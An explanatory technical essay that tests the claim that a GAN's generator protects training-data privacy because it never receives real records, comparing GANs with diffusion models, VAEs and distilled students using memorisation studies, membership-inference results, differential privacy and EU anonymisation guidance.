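# GAN generators and the privacy of training data: the argument that the generator never sees real records, and the evidence

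## The claim that a GAN's generator never sees real data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train together until one can produce convincing synthetic data, such as pictures of people who do not exist or table rows for invented patients. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and tested it on small images of digits, faces and everyday objects. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that GANs have since been largely replaced as image generators by diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. But GANs are still widely used for synthetic health records, according to *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*.

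A hospital or bank might want to share synthetic records instead of its real ones. Whether that protects the people in the real records depends on how much information about each of them ends up in the synthetic ones. A common argument is that little or none does, because a GAN's generator, the network that produces the synthetic records, never receives a real one during training.

### One round of training

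The *generator*, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a synthetic record G(z). Before training, its output is noise. The *discriminator*, D, takes a real or synthetic record and estimates the probability that it is real. (In Wasserstein GANs, a later variant, the discriminator is called a critic and returns an unbounded score instead of a probability.) Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

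Both networks train on one quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real record and E is an average, over real records in the first term and over random inputs in the second. V is high when the discriminator scores real records near 1 and synthetic ones near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's parameters to lower it. One round goes like this:

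1. The training program draws a batch of m real records and m lists of random numbers, and the generator turns the lists into m synthetic records.
2. The discriminator scores all 2m records. The program computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which each discriminator parameter would have to move to raise V on this batch, and moves the parameters a little that way.
3. The program draws m fresh lists of random numbers. The generator turns them into new synthetic records, and the updated discriminator scores those. No real record enters here.
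4. The program computes how log(1 − D(G(z))) changes with each generator parameter, and moves those parameters to lower it.

The algorithm allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but the 2014 experiments used one, the cheapest choice.

Step 4 uses the chain rule. The program first calculates how the discriminator's score would change if each value in the synthetic record changed slightly, then how each of those values depends on the generator's parameters. Suppose the generator produces a male patient with a pregnancy code, and the discriminator scores the record 0.08. The gradient might show that the score rises as the sex field moves towards female, and the update then makes the generator more likely to produce a female patient with that code.

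The quantity that step 4 lowers includes D but not the real record x. D's parameters, however, depend on every real record in every earlier batch. The generator therefore has *indirect access* to the real data, meaning that its only source of information about them is the discriminator's gradient. The same holds for a variant that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for early training, which updates the generator's parameters to raise log D(G(z)) and gives stronger gradients while the fakes are still poor.

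GAN training is meant to carry information about the real data into the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity and an ideal discriminator at each step, the generator's output distribution converges to the distribution of the real data. The open question is whether the generator learns only patterns that many records share or also details peculiar to one record.

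Some models with "GAN" in their names don't fit this description either. *Data Anonymization for Pervasive Health Care* notes that medGAN, which generates synthetic patient records, combines a GAN with an autoencoder, a network that learns by compressing records and rebuilding them.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea goes back to section 6 of "Generative Adversarial Nets" (Goodfellow et al., 2014), which lists the advantages of the design, most of them computational. It adds that GANs "may also gain some statistical advantage" because the generator learns only through gradients that flow through the discriminator, so that components of the input "are not copied directly into the generator's parameters". This remark is about how well the model might learn. The paper has no experiment that isolates the effect, and it never mentions privacy.

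In the paper, Goodfellow and colleagues printed samples beside the nearest training image to show that the generator had not stored the training set. So they treated copying as something to check for, whatever the architecture. Their few grids of samples would expose wholesale copying, but would probably miss a generator that reproduced one training image in ten thousand.

For some years, researchers mentioned the generator's lack of direct access to real data mainly to explain how GANs learn. Creswell, White and colleagues (2017), for example, wrote in *Generative Adversarial Networks* that the generator "has no direct access to real images". *PPGAN* (2019) then applied the same fact to privacy. It argues that because the generator receives only the discriminator's feedback, it is enough to add noise to the discriminator's training and give that network a formal guarantee, which the generator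 inherits by the post-processing theorem. This is a careful use of indirect access, because the protection comes from the noise and the architecture only determines where to add it.

A looser version of the claim circulates in industry. AI Magazine (2025) drew on a keynote by Iain Brown, head of data science for Northern Europe at the analytics software company SAS. "The generative model never, ever sees real data," Brown said, adding that the discriminator has seen some. The quotation sits directly above a passage headed "Privacy by design", and a reader could easily connect the two. That passage also discusses differential privacy, a formal method, so the article does not rely only on what the generator sees. Healthcare Digital (2025) ran the same passage for health-care readers that December.

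Brown's sentence is true of the generator, one of a GAN's two networks, but false of the GAN as a whole, and the two terms are easy to confuse. *Using synthetic data to bridge production and development* (2025), a post on SAS's blog, advises customers to train in the production environment, where the real financial data is stored, because "The GAN needs to see the real data".

The argument has also spread beyond GANs. *SecretFan* (2026) pairs a discriminator with a software-testing tool that writes records from a grammar. It bases much of its privacy argument on the generator not having trained on the original data, although the discriminator's feedback steers the generator. *SecretFan* reports that no output exactly matched a real record, and it also studies when partial records would match. These checks are sensible, but an exact-match test cannot detect a near copy.

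### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who repeats that the generator never sees real data could mean any of these:

- In a standard GAN, no real record is ever an input to the generator.
- GANs therefore leak less about their training records than other generative models do.
- The output of a GAN is therefore private.

The generator in the 2014 algorithm takes no real record as input, as anyone can confirm by reading its update. This describes how information about the real records reaches the generator, but not how much of it does.

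Whether GANs leak less training data than other models has to be measured. The answer could depend on the model they are compared with, and GANs could leak less than every alternative and still leak a lot. Their architecture does give some reason to expect a difference. A diffusion model is trained directly to recover particular real images from noisy copies, whereas a GAN generator's objective does not require it to reproduce any particular record.

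The step to private output is the weakest of the three. A police sketch artist never sees the suspect and works only from a witness's answers, yet the drawing can identify someone. A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the discriminator passes on little about any one record, because its parameters summarise many records at once and the generator gets only averaged gradients from it. This is probably the best defence available, but it concerns only how much information gets through, and training repeats the exchange many thousands of times. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) takes it as known that GANs leak information about their training data, citing both memorised samples and attacks that detect members of the training set. Private output therefore cannot be a general property of GANs.

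People make the same claim about all kinds of synthetic data. MIT's *3 Questions* (2025) introduces the subject by stating that such data "don't contain real-world information". If that were literally true, any generator would be useless.

### Terms for measuring leakage

A model has *memorised* training records when it reproduces them, or near copies of them, beyond what the population's patterns explain. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, the image generator Stable Diffusion, prompted with the name Ann Graham Lotz, returned a nearly identical copy of a photograph of her from its training set. The two images were 0.031 apart in pixel distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt for Barack Obama produced a recognisable picture of him that was more than 0.3 from every training image, so they did not count it as memorised. The definition is deliberately narrow, and a model can harm someone's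 privacy without meeting it.

*Extraction* is an attack that recovers training records from a model's outputs when the attacker doesn't already have those records. Nasr and colleagues generated 500 images for each of many captions and looked for groups of at least ten near-identical images. Images generated from different random noise should vary, so such a group suggests that the model has stored a training image.

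*Membership inference* is an attack that determines whether a given record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record and learns only that it was included, which can itself be sensitive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026): anyone who can tell that a dataset about a rowing club's members included Alex learns that Alex is a member.

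Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. For example, an attack that flags 60 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members has a TPR of 6% at an FPR of 0.1%, which is sixty times the TPR of random guessing at the same FPR.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC can be misleading, because an attack that is certain about 6% of members and guesses on everyone else has an AUC of only 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53. That looks like failure, but the attack has exposed 60 of every thousand members. For privacy, TPR at a low FPR is usually more informative.

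*Differential privacy* (DP) is a guarantee about a procedure, such as training a network and releasing it. Lin and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 1% chance without your record can have at most about a 2.7% chance with it, so a small ε means strong protection. The δ term allows for failure and has to be tiny, because a procedure that publishes one complete file, picked at random from 10,000 patients, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

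The definition also limits membership inference. If S is the set of outputs that lead an attacker to declare your record a member, the inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. At ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR cannot exceed about 0.27% plus δ, so the attack with a 6% TPR would be impossible. The usual way to train a network with such a guarantee is DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise.

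*Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) measures image quality and variety, and lower is better. It passes real and synthetic images through an image-recognition network and compares the averages and covariances of the resulting features. A generator that reproduced its entire training set would score almost perfectly, so a good FID is not evidence of privacy.

### Anonymity in EU law

The claim matters legally because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), an AI model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set from the model, and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, are both insignificant. Training methods such as differential privacy count as evidence, but no single item on the EDPB's list is enough, and the EDPB warns that personal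 data may stay "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A company that argues its generator received no real records as input would still have to show what personal data an attacker could get from the model.

The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines extend this reasoning to synthetic data. The draft was open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). One test the guidelines suggest is to produce the data twice, with and without a person's records, and see whether an inference about that person works only when the records are included.

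## Where real records enter training in GANs and in other generative models

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a number called the *loss*. If the loss formula contains a real record x, then x directly affects how the parameters change. Checking each kind of model for x in the loss of the network that generates records helps us judge whether a GAN's architecture gives any reason to expect less leakage.

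### Losses that contain the record

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of two networks. An encoder compresses x into a short code z, with some randomness, and a decoder turns codes back into records. Once training ends, the decoder alone generates synthetic records, from random codes. The standard objective, which van den Burg and Williams (2021) set out in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, amounts to lowering

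−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the decoder, given the code for x, assigns x a low probability. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, q(z | x), is from p(z), the distribution of random codes the decoder will receive when it generates new records. So training makes the decoder better at rebuilding particular real records.

*Autoregressive models* generate a record piece by piece, as most language models do with text. Their loss is −log p(x), where

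log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

If the columns of a table are age, sex and diagnosis, training raises the probability of each patient's actual age, then of the actual sex given that age, then of the actual diagnosis given both.

A *normalising flow* has the same loss, −log p(x), but uses an invertible network f that turns records into noise. Running f backwards turns noise into records. Its log-likelihood is

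log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

where the last term corrects for the way f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Here x passes through the very parameters that will later generate.

*Diffusion models* learn by removing noise. Training makes a noisy copy of a record, x_t = a·x + σ·ε, where ε is a list of random numbers and a and σ depend on the noise level t. The network F then tries to recover the original, and its loss is

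E‖F(x_t, t) − x‖²

Some implementations instead predict the noise or the *score*, which is the direction to move a noisy point to make it more probable. Each of these predictions can be converted into the others. In *flow matching*, a closely related method, the network predicts the difference between the record and the noise, so the real record is still part of the target.

In a standard GAN, by contrast, x appears only in the discriminator's loss. The generator's loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), has no x in it.

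### What a perfect denoiser does with a finite dataset

The contrast is sharpest for diffusion models, because we can work out exactly what minimizes their loss. Suppose the training set has n records and F can represent any function.

A given noisy point x_t could have come from any of the n records, since different noise could have produced it from each. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the candidates, each weighted by the probability that x_t came from it. With Gaussian noise, that gives

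F*(x_t, t) = w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x_t − a·x_i‖² / 2σ²)

For example, suppose the dataset holds only two ages, 30 and 50, a = 1, and the noisy value is 44. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55 and the best guess is 41, which matches neither record. If the standard deviation is 2, practically all the weight is on 50, so the best guess is almost exactly 50.

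Generation runs from high noise to low, so the guesses go from blurred averages to single records. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which the closer the sample is to a training record, the more weight that record gets and the more strongly it pulls the sample towards itself, until the sample matches one training record. A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would therefore return only its training set.

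*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that the training loss equals a weighted squared distance between the network and this optimum, plus a constant. Lowering the loss on the whole training set therefore brings the network closer, by that measure, to a model that copies its training records. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (2024) derives the same optimum for table rows, the form that much hospital and bank data takes.

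Likelihood losses have a similar optimum. For a finite set of discrete training records, the average of log p(x) is highest when p is the *empirical distribution*, which puts equal weight on each training record and none elsewhere.

### The case for the GAN

Someone who expects GANs to leak less than other generative models can compare the models' losses and make a much fuller argument than that the generator never sees real data.

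The generator's update depends on the discriminator's gradient at a synthetic record G(z), never at a real record x. For a fixed discriminator, the generator's best output is whichever one the discriminator scores highest, which need not be a real record. The generator's loss does not measure how close its output is to any patient's record.

Likelihood losses also penalise omissions. Since −log p(x) grows without limit as p(x) approaches zero, a model with that loss has to keep some probability near every training record, including the only patient with a rare disease. Van den Burg and Williams argue that memorisation arises in such places, where a single record can support the whole local density. They estimated how much the log-probability of an image rises when the training set includes it. For a VAE on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the scores ran from about −180 to about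 900, with a median of 97. Each image has 3,072 values, so the median is only about 0.03 per value. Highly memorised images were not always outliers, and memorisation could appear early in training. A GAN generator, by contrast, has no term in its loss for a record that it fails to produce. If it never generates anyone like the rare patient, the synthetic data are incomplete, but the patient's privacy is probably better protected.

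When the training loss includes the real record x, an attacker who has the network and a candidate record can approximate the loss on that record and check whether it is unusually low. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, built a membership inference attack this way against rectified flow, a common form of flow matching. They had the network estimate the clean image from many noisy versions of the candidate, averaged the estimates, and measured how far the average was from the candidate. They then divided this error by the size of the image as a JPEG file, because simple pictures give low errors whether or not they were in the training set. The signal was strongest halfway between noise and image. A GAN generator has no loss on x to compute, so an attacker who has only the generator needs a different method.

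This describes the losses correctly, but the discriminator keeps adapting to real records. Against an ideal discriminator, a generator trained on a finite dataset also does best by reproducing that dataset. If both kinds of model do best by copying their training data, the comparison depends on how close each comes to doing so in practice.

### Why trained diffusion models usually stop short of copying

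*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) attributes any originality in a diffusion model to its failure to optimise the training objective perfectly. Much of the theory from 2025 and 2026 is about why this failure occurs so reliably.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 samples and counted a sample as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Sample quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began much later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, so with 1,024 images it would start at around 300,000 steps. Between those two points the network produced good faces that were not copies,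 and this interval grew in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Bonnaire and colleagues found the same scaling when they used the whole dataset at every step, which rules out the explanation that a larger dataset shows the network each photograph less often. They attribute the scaling to the shape of the function that the network has to learn. At low noise the ideal denoiser is jagged, because it must jump from one training record to the next. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the smooth approximation happens to be close to the right answer for the whole population. The jagged details take longer to learn the more records there are.

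Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, repeated the experiment on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and also varied the size of the network. The onset of memorisation again scaled with the number of images, and larger networks memorised sooner. They consider it largely settled that large diffusion models avoid memorising because training ends long before copying would begin. They also found that generated images were about equally far from training and test images, by FID and other metrics, even while the model was shifting from novel images to copies, so FID could not have revealed the change.

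Other explanations probably contribute. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) argues that large learning rates keep training away from the memorising optimum. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which compute each pixel from a small neighbourhood and treat all positions alike, so they cannot represent the ideal denoiser. The best such a network can do is assemble a mosaic of patches from different training images. Their formula for that mosaic, which needs no training apart from one calibrated setting, closely predicted the outputs of real convolutional networks (a median r² of about 0.95 for the best networks). With attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image, the figure fell to about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The mosaic as a whole is new, but its patches come from training images, and a small patch could still contain something identifying.

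These results are averages over a dataset, but a privacy risk can fall on a few people in it. Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on a CIFAR-10 subset in which they repeated 50 images from each of two classes five times. In those classes, 74.5% of the generated images were near copies of training images, by a similarity measure designed to detect copies, compared with none in the other eight classes. A hospital table that lists the same patient after every visit could have the same problem, whatever its total size. Stable Diffusion produced the copy of Ann Graham Lotz's photograph despite its vast training set.

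In a diffusion model, the amount of data and the length of training usually protect the training records, not the loss. Supporters of GANs can fairly call this protection fragile because it depends on stopping in time. But a GAN's protection also depends on training, since the generator's loss contains a discriminator that keeps learning from real records.

### GANs whose generators do train on real records

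Before crediting a particular GAN with indirect access, one has to check that it has the standard design. Many do not.

medGAN, the patient-record generator with an autoencoder attached, is a good example because its output is just the kind of data to which people apply the argument. Choi, Biswal and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their records were lists of diagnosis, medication and procedure codes, with a 0, a 1 or a count for each. An ordinary GAN struggles with such data, since the discriminator's gradient depends on small changes to continuous values. medGAN gets round this in two stages:

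1. An encoder and a decoder train on real patient records, to make the decoder's output as close as possible to the original record.
2. The GAN training begins with the decoder attached to the end of the generator. The synthetic record is now Dec(G(z)), and each generator update adjusts the decoder too.

Every synthetic patient record therefore passes through a layer whose starting weights were learned by reconstructing real records. Choi and colleagues describe the combination as a generator with an extra pre-trained hidden layer. In the second stage, real records enter only through the discriminator, but the network as a whole took real records as input in the first stage.

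medGAN's developers based their privacy argument on a comparison with conventionally de-identified records, not on the architecture. They noted that de-identified records often still correspond one to one to real patients, whereas a medGAN record has no explicit link to anyone. They thought this intuitively suggested better privacy, but that the claim needed testing and would be difficult to prove.

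Their main test was for attribute disclosure, where an attacker who knows part of a patient's record tries to infer the rest. They used MIMIC-III, a public dataset with 46,520 intensive-care patients and 1,071 codes after grouping. They assumed the attacker knew some attributes of 1% of the patients in the training data, about 370 people. For each patient, the attacker found the most similar synthetic records and guessed every other code by majority vote among them. With 8 to 16 known attributes, the attacker recovered fewer than 10% of the patient's remaining codes (the sensitivity), and fewer than 20% of the guessed codes were right (the precision). When they varied the amount of synthetic data, the attack worked best with a single nearest neighbour, and its sensitivity stayed below 25%.

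Those figures are only partly reassuring. The known attributes were selected at random, and the average patient had about 11 of the 1,071 codes. If the selection was uniform, 16 attributes would include a code the patient had only about one time in six. Otherwise, the attacker would know only conditions the patient did not have. A colleague or relative who knows two real diagnoses is in a much better position. The test also did not compare these patients with patients outside the training set, so it cannot separate what the synthetic data revealed about them from what it revealed about patients in general.

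A second test, for membership, did include records from outside the training set. The attacker held complete records, half of them from the training set, and declared a record a member if some synthetic record differed from it in few enough codes. Counting only exact matches, the attack found about 10% of the members. Its precision was mostly about 50%, no better than guessing. When the attacker knew fewer than a hundred patients, precision reached about 80%, but at 10% sensitivity that figure would rest on roughly a dozen records declared members. Choi and colleagues ran these tests only on the complete medGAN, not on a version without the pre-trained decoder, so the results don't show how much the decoder's contact with real records matters.

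CTGAN, which Lei Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019 for tables with both numerical and categorical columns, is closer to the standard design because no loss compares its generator's output with a real row. But the real table shapes the generator in other ways. Before training, CTGAN fits a mixture of bell curves to each numerical column. The generator outputs a choice of curve and a position within it, so the real column's statistics go into every synthetic value in that column. During training, the generator receives a condition, such as "diagnosis = asthma", and an extra loss term penalises it for producing a row that doesn't meet the condition.

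CTGAN takes its conditions from the real table. To keep rare categories from vanishing, it picks categories according to the logarithm of their frequency, then gives the critic real rows that match. Suppose that a yes/no column has one "yes" among 10,000 patients. The usual implementation weights each category by log(count + 1), so "yes" gets about 7% of the draws for that column instead of 0.01%, and the matching real row is always the same patient's. This makes the synthetic data more useful, but it also gives the critic the record of the most identifiable person in the table hundreds of times more often than uniform sampling would.

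Image-to-image GANs depart further from the standard design. The generator in pix2pix, which Phillip Isola and colleagues published in 2017, takes a real image, such as a street map, and produces another, such as an aerial photograph. Its loss is the usual adversarial term plus a large multiple of the average pixel difference between its output and the true photograph. CycleGAN, from the same research group, needs no matched pairs. It translates an image into the other style and back, and penalises any difference from the original. In both, real images are the generator's inputs and also targets in its loss. A hospital that uses such a model to turn one kind of scan into another therefore cannot claim that its generator never saw a patient's scan.

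### Generators distilled from diffusion models

Indirect access to real records has also reappeared outside GANs. A diffusion model needs many steps to make one image, so developers often train a second network, the *student*, to do the same in one or a few steps. This process is called *distillation*, and the original model is the *teacher*.

In *distribution matching distillation*, the student G turns noise z directly into an image. Training adds noise to that image to get x_t, and two other networks evaluate the result. The frozen teacher gives the score of x_t under the real images' distribution, as it learned it. An auxiliary network, which trains only on the student's own output, gives the score under the student's distribution. As Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write it in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, the student's update is proportional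 to

E[(s_student(x_t) − s_teacher(x_t)) · ∂G(z)/∂θ]

where θ stands for the student's parameters. This closely resembles step 4 of GAN training. Other networks evaluate a synthetic image and return a direction, and the chain rule carries it back into the generator. If anything, the access is even more indirect, since a GAN's discriminator receives fresh real records in every round and here there need be none at all. *Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation* (2025), for example, distils versions of Stable Diffusion with text prompts alone, and uses 480,000 real image-text pairs only in an optional enhancement.

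Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, formulate distillation as a search for the data on which the given teacher would be optimal. The search succeeds when the student's output has the same distribution as the teacher's training data. So a student that never receives a real record could, in the ideal case, recover the entire training distribution, or the dataset itself if the teacher had fitted a finite dataset perfectly. They treat this as a problem, and their method mixes the samples that someone wants removed into the student's output during training, so that the student only has to generate the rest.

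*Consistency distillation* adds noise to a real image, uses the teacher to remove a little of it, and trains the student to produce the same output from the noisier and less noisy versions. The real image therefore enters the student's loss, but only in noisy form.

Across all these designs, the real record x enters the loss of the generating network as follows.

| Model | What lowers the generating network's loss | Does x enter that loss? |
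|---|---|---|
| VAE | Rebuilding x from its code | Yes |
| Autoregressive model | Higher probability for each piece of x | Yes |
| Normalising flow | Higher density at x | Yes |
| Diffusion, flow matching | Recovering x, or its difference from the noise | Yes |
| Standard GAN | A higher discriminator score for G(z) | No |
| medGAN | Rebuilding x (decoder, before GAN training), then a higher discriminator score | Yes, for the decoder |
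| CTGAN | A higher critic score, and meeting the condition | No, but the conditions and column statistics come from real rows |
| pix2pix, CycleGAN | A higher discriminator score, and closeness to a real image | Yes |
| Consistency distillation | The same answer for neighbouring noisy versions of x | Yes, with noise |
| Distribution matching distillation without data | Agreement between the student's score and the teacher's | No, but the student usually starts from the teacher's weights |

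In the last entry, the student usually starts as a copy of the teacher, which was trained directly on real images. The claim that the generator never saw real data is therefore true only of the distillation step.

Experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether students inherit what their teachers memorised. Jiang and Zou tested consistency distillation on teachers that had memorised heavily. With 3,000 to 6,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 18% to 22% of the teachers' outputs were near copies, compared with 0.4% to 2.8% of the students', at similar image quality. In the experiment with repeated images, copying in the repeated classes fell from 74.5% to 33.5%. The equivalent figures for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, were 7.4% and zero. With Stable Diffusion, the average similarity between generated and training images fell much less, from 0.36 to 0.34 in one setting.

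A third of the output in the repeated classes is still a lot of copying, and the share tended to increase slowly during distillation. Even so, these students copied far less than their teachers, although they received noisy real images throughout. Whether a generator is exposed to real records is evidently a poor guide to how much it copies. Jiang and Zou offer an explanation based on a simplified network, in which distillation mostly reinforces patterns that many records share rather than those specific to single records.

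Li, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, studied distribution matching, the method that looks most like a GAN. Its loss depends only on the student's overall output distribution, so the student is free to produce any of the teacher's images from any given noise. On handwritten digits, the student still gave nearly the same digit as the teacher for the same noise. The mean squared distance between matching outputs was only about 4% above the minimum that any re-pairing could achieve, but on a simple two-dimensional chessboard pattern it was more than nine times the minimum. They trained without any adversarial loss and found no sign that the teacher had memorised its training images, so the student had not inherited memorisation. The digit result suggests that a student can track its teacher image by image even when the loss does not require it, so a teacher with memorised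 images might pass them on. Neither study ran the experiment that would settle this, which is to use distribution matching without real data to train a student from a teacher known to have memorised images.

Language models offer a closer parallel to the GAN in one respect, because some student models receive private data only through another model. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students memorised less than models fine-tuned in the standard way, and did not inherit most of the examples that only their teachers had memorised. It also cites earlier work on machine translation in which students typically did inherit them. *Leaky Students* (2026) examined a method in which the student writes its own answers and learns from feedback that draws on a reference answer, which is not part of the student's training input. Its membership inference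 attack still detected which examples had been in the training set, and outperformed the other attacks on all fifteen target models. Some of the signal was detectable from the student's text alone. Fine-tuning with differential privacy brought the attack close to guessing, but the students also gained less from their training.

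## What the discriminator's gradient passes on about a record

The easiest way to see how much the discriminator's gradient can convey about one person is to isolate that gradient in the generator's update and then work through a very small example.

### Splitting the generator's update

Let g = G(z) be a synthetic record, L the generator's loss on it, and θ the generator's parameters. The chain rule gives

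∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂g · ∂g/∂θ

Computing the first factor, ∂L/∂g, requires the discriminator, so the result depends on what the discriminator has learned from real records. Computing the second factor, the Jacobian ∂g/∂θ, requires only the generator and the random input z.

Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) use this split in *GS-WGAN* to decide where a private GAN needs noise. They add noise only to the first factor because the Jacobian is "computed independent of training data". Strictly, that independence holds only within a single update. The Jacobian depends on the current θ, which depends on earlier gradients, so it can reflect what the generator has already learned about real records, but it adds no new information about them.

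The discriminator's gradient has one number for every value in the synthetic record, or 49,152 for a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels, and the generator gets a new gradient for each image in each batch. This leaves plenty of room for detail about individual records. Whether that detail reaches the generator depends on what the discriminator has learned and how its score varies around the synthetic records. By contrast, *U Can't Gen This?* (2024), a survey of ways to protect data from generative AI, suggests that GANs may copy less than diffusion models because their generators learn only from a "very high-level abstraction" of the training data.

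### One record, one step

Suppose the training set is a single number x, such as the years since one patient's diagnosis. The discriminator has one parameter, w, and computes D(v) = sigmoid(w·v), where sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score into a probability. The generator ignores its random input and always outputs a number θ. Both parameters start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, so each update adds the whole gradient. The generator is trained to increase log D(θ), a variant often called the non-saturating loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for early training.

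1. The discriminator raises log D(x) + log(1 − D(θ)). The gradient for w is (1 − D(x))·x − D(θ)·θ. With w = 0, D returns 1/2 for any input, and θ = 0 removes the second term. The gradient is x/2, so w becomes x/2.
2. The generator raises log D(θ). The gradient for θ is (1 − D(θ))·w. Since θ is still 0, D(θ) is still 1/2, and the gradient is 1/2 · x/2. So θ becomes x/4.

Anyone who has the generator and knows the training settings can recover x exactly by multiplying the generator's output by four, even though the generator never received x. Giving the generator only indirect access to real records therefore does not protect them by itself.

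Now suppose the batch has two records, 2 and 4. The discriminator averages their gradients, so w becomes 1.5 and θ becomes 0.75. Multiplying θ by four gives 3, the mean. Records of 1 and 5 would have produced the same generator, as would 3 and 3, so the attacker can't tell which pair was in the data. The sound part of the argument for GANs is that mixing hides individuals, and that in a large batch each record accounts for only a tiny part of the update.

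Mixing records gives only limited protection. An attacker who already knows that one of the two records is 2 can work out that the other is 4. The protection also weakens as training continues. In the second round the discriminator weights each record by 1 − D(x), which is no longer the same for every record, so the update depends on more than the mean. After two rounds on the same batch, θ is about 1.069 if the records are 2 and 4, and about 1.065 if they are 3 and 3. That difference is tiny, and a single number could never pin down a large dataset, but a real generator has millions of parameters and trains for many thousands of rounds.

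The same weighting can also help privacy, because a record barely affects the discriminator once the discriminator gives it a high probability of being real. If the single record in the earlier example is x = 4, it pushes w up by 2 in the first round. By the second round D(4) is 0.9997, and the push is only about 0.0013.

### Where an ideal critic's gradient points

For Wasserstein GANs, there is an exact result about what the gradient would convey if the critic were perfect. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that records must be moved to turn the synthetic distribution into the real one. The plan that achieves this minimum matches synthetic records with real ones. The critic gives every record a score, and two records' scores cannot differ by more than the distance between the records.

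Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, worked out the gradient of the best possible critic f. If the plan matches the synthetic record g with the real record x, then f(x) − f(g) equals the full distance ‖x − g‖, so the score has to climb as steeply as the rule allows all the way from g to x. A function that already has the maximum slope in one direction can't have any slope at right angles to it. Therefore

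∇f(g) = (x − g) / ‖x − g‖

which is an arrow of length 1 from the synthetic record straight towards the matched real one.

Suppose a synthetic patient aged 68 with a blood pressure of 158 is matched with a real patient aged 71 with a blood pressure of 162. The difference is (3, 4), the distance is 5, and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Moving the synthetic patient five units in the gradient's direction produces the real one. The gradient doesn't include the distance, but the generator gets a new gradient after every update, so it could reach the real record in small steps. Since the training set is finite, the gradient points at an actual person's record rather than a high-level abstraction of the data.

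In practice, critics fall well short of this. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) points out that the result needs a differentiable critic and pairs drawn from the optimal transport plan. Training instead enforces the slope along lines between randomly paired real and synthetic records, which are very likely not pairs in that plan. Gulrajani and colleagues also gave the critic only five updates for each generator update, so it never reached the optimum. I expect a trained critic's gradient usually points towards regions where real records are common, and towards single records mainly where data are sparse.

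### Discriminators that store more than their generators show

BigGAN, a large image generator, is the best-known case of a discriminator that fitted its training data closely without visible copying by the generator. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tested the trained discriminator on real ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was above 98% on the training images but 50% to 55% on held-out ones, about what guessing would achieve. They concluded that the discriminator was memorising the training set, and considered this consistent with its role, which is to "distill the training data" into a useful signal for the generator.

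They then checked whether the generator had memorised images too. For a few generated samples, they found the most similar training images of the same class, comparing both pixels and the features of image-recognition networks. The closest matches were visibly different from the samples. This suggests that much of what the discriminator stored never reached the generator, though a check on a few samples would miss a rare copy.

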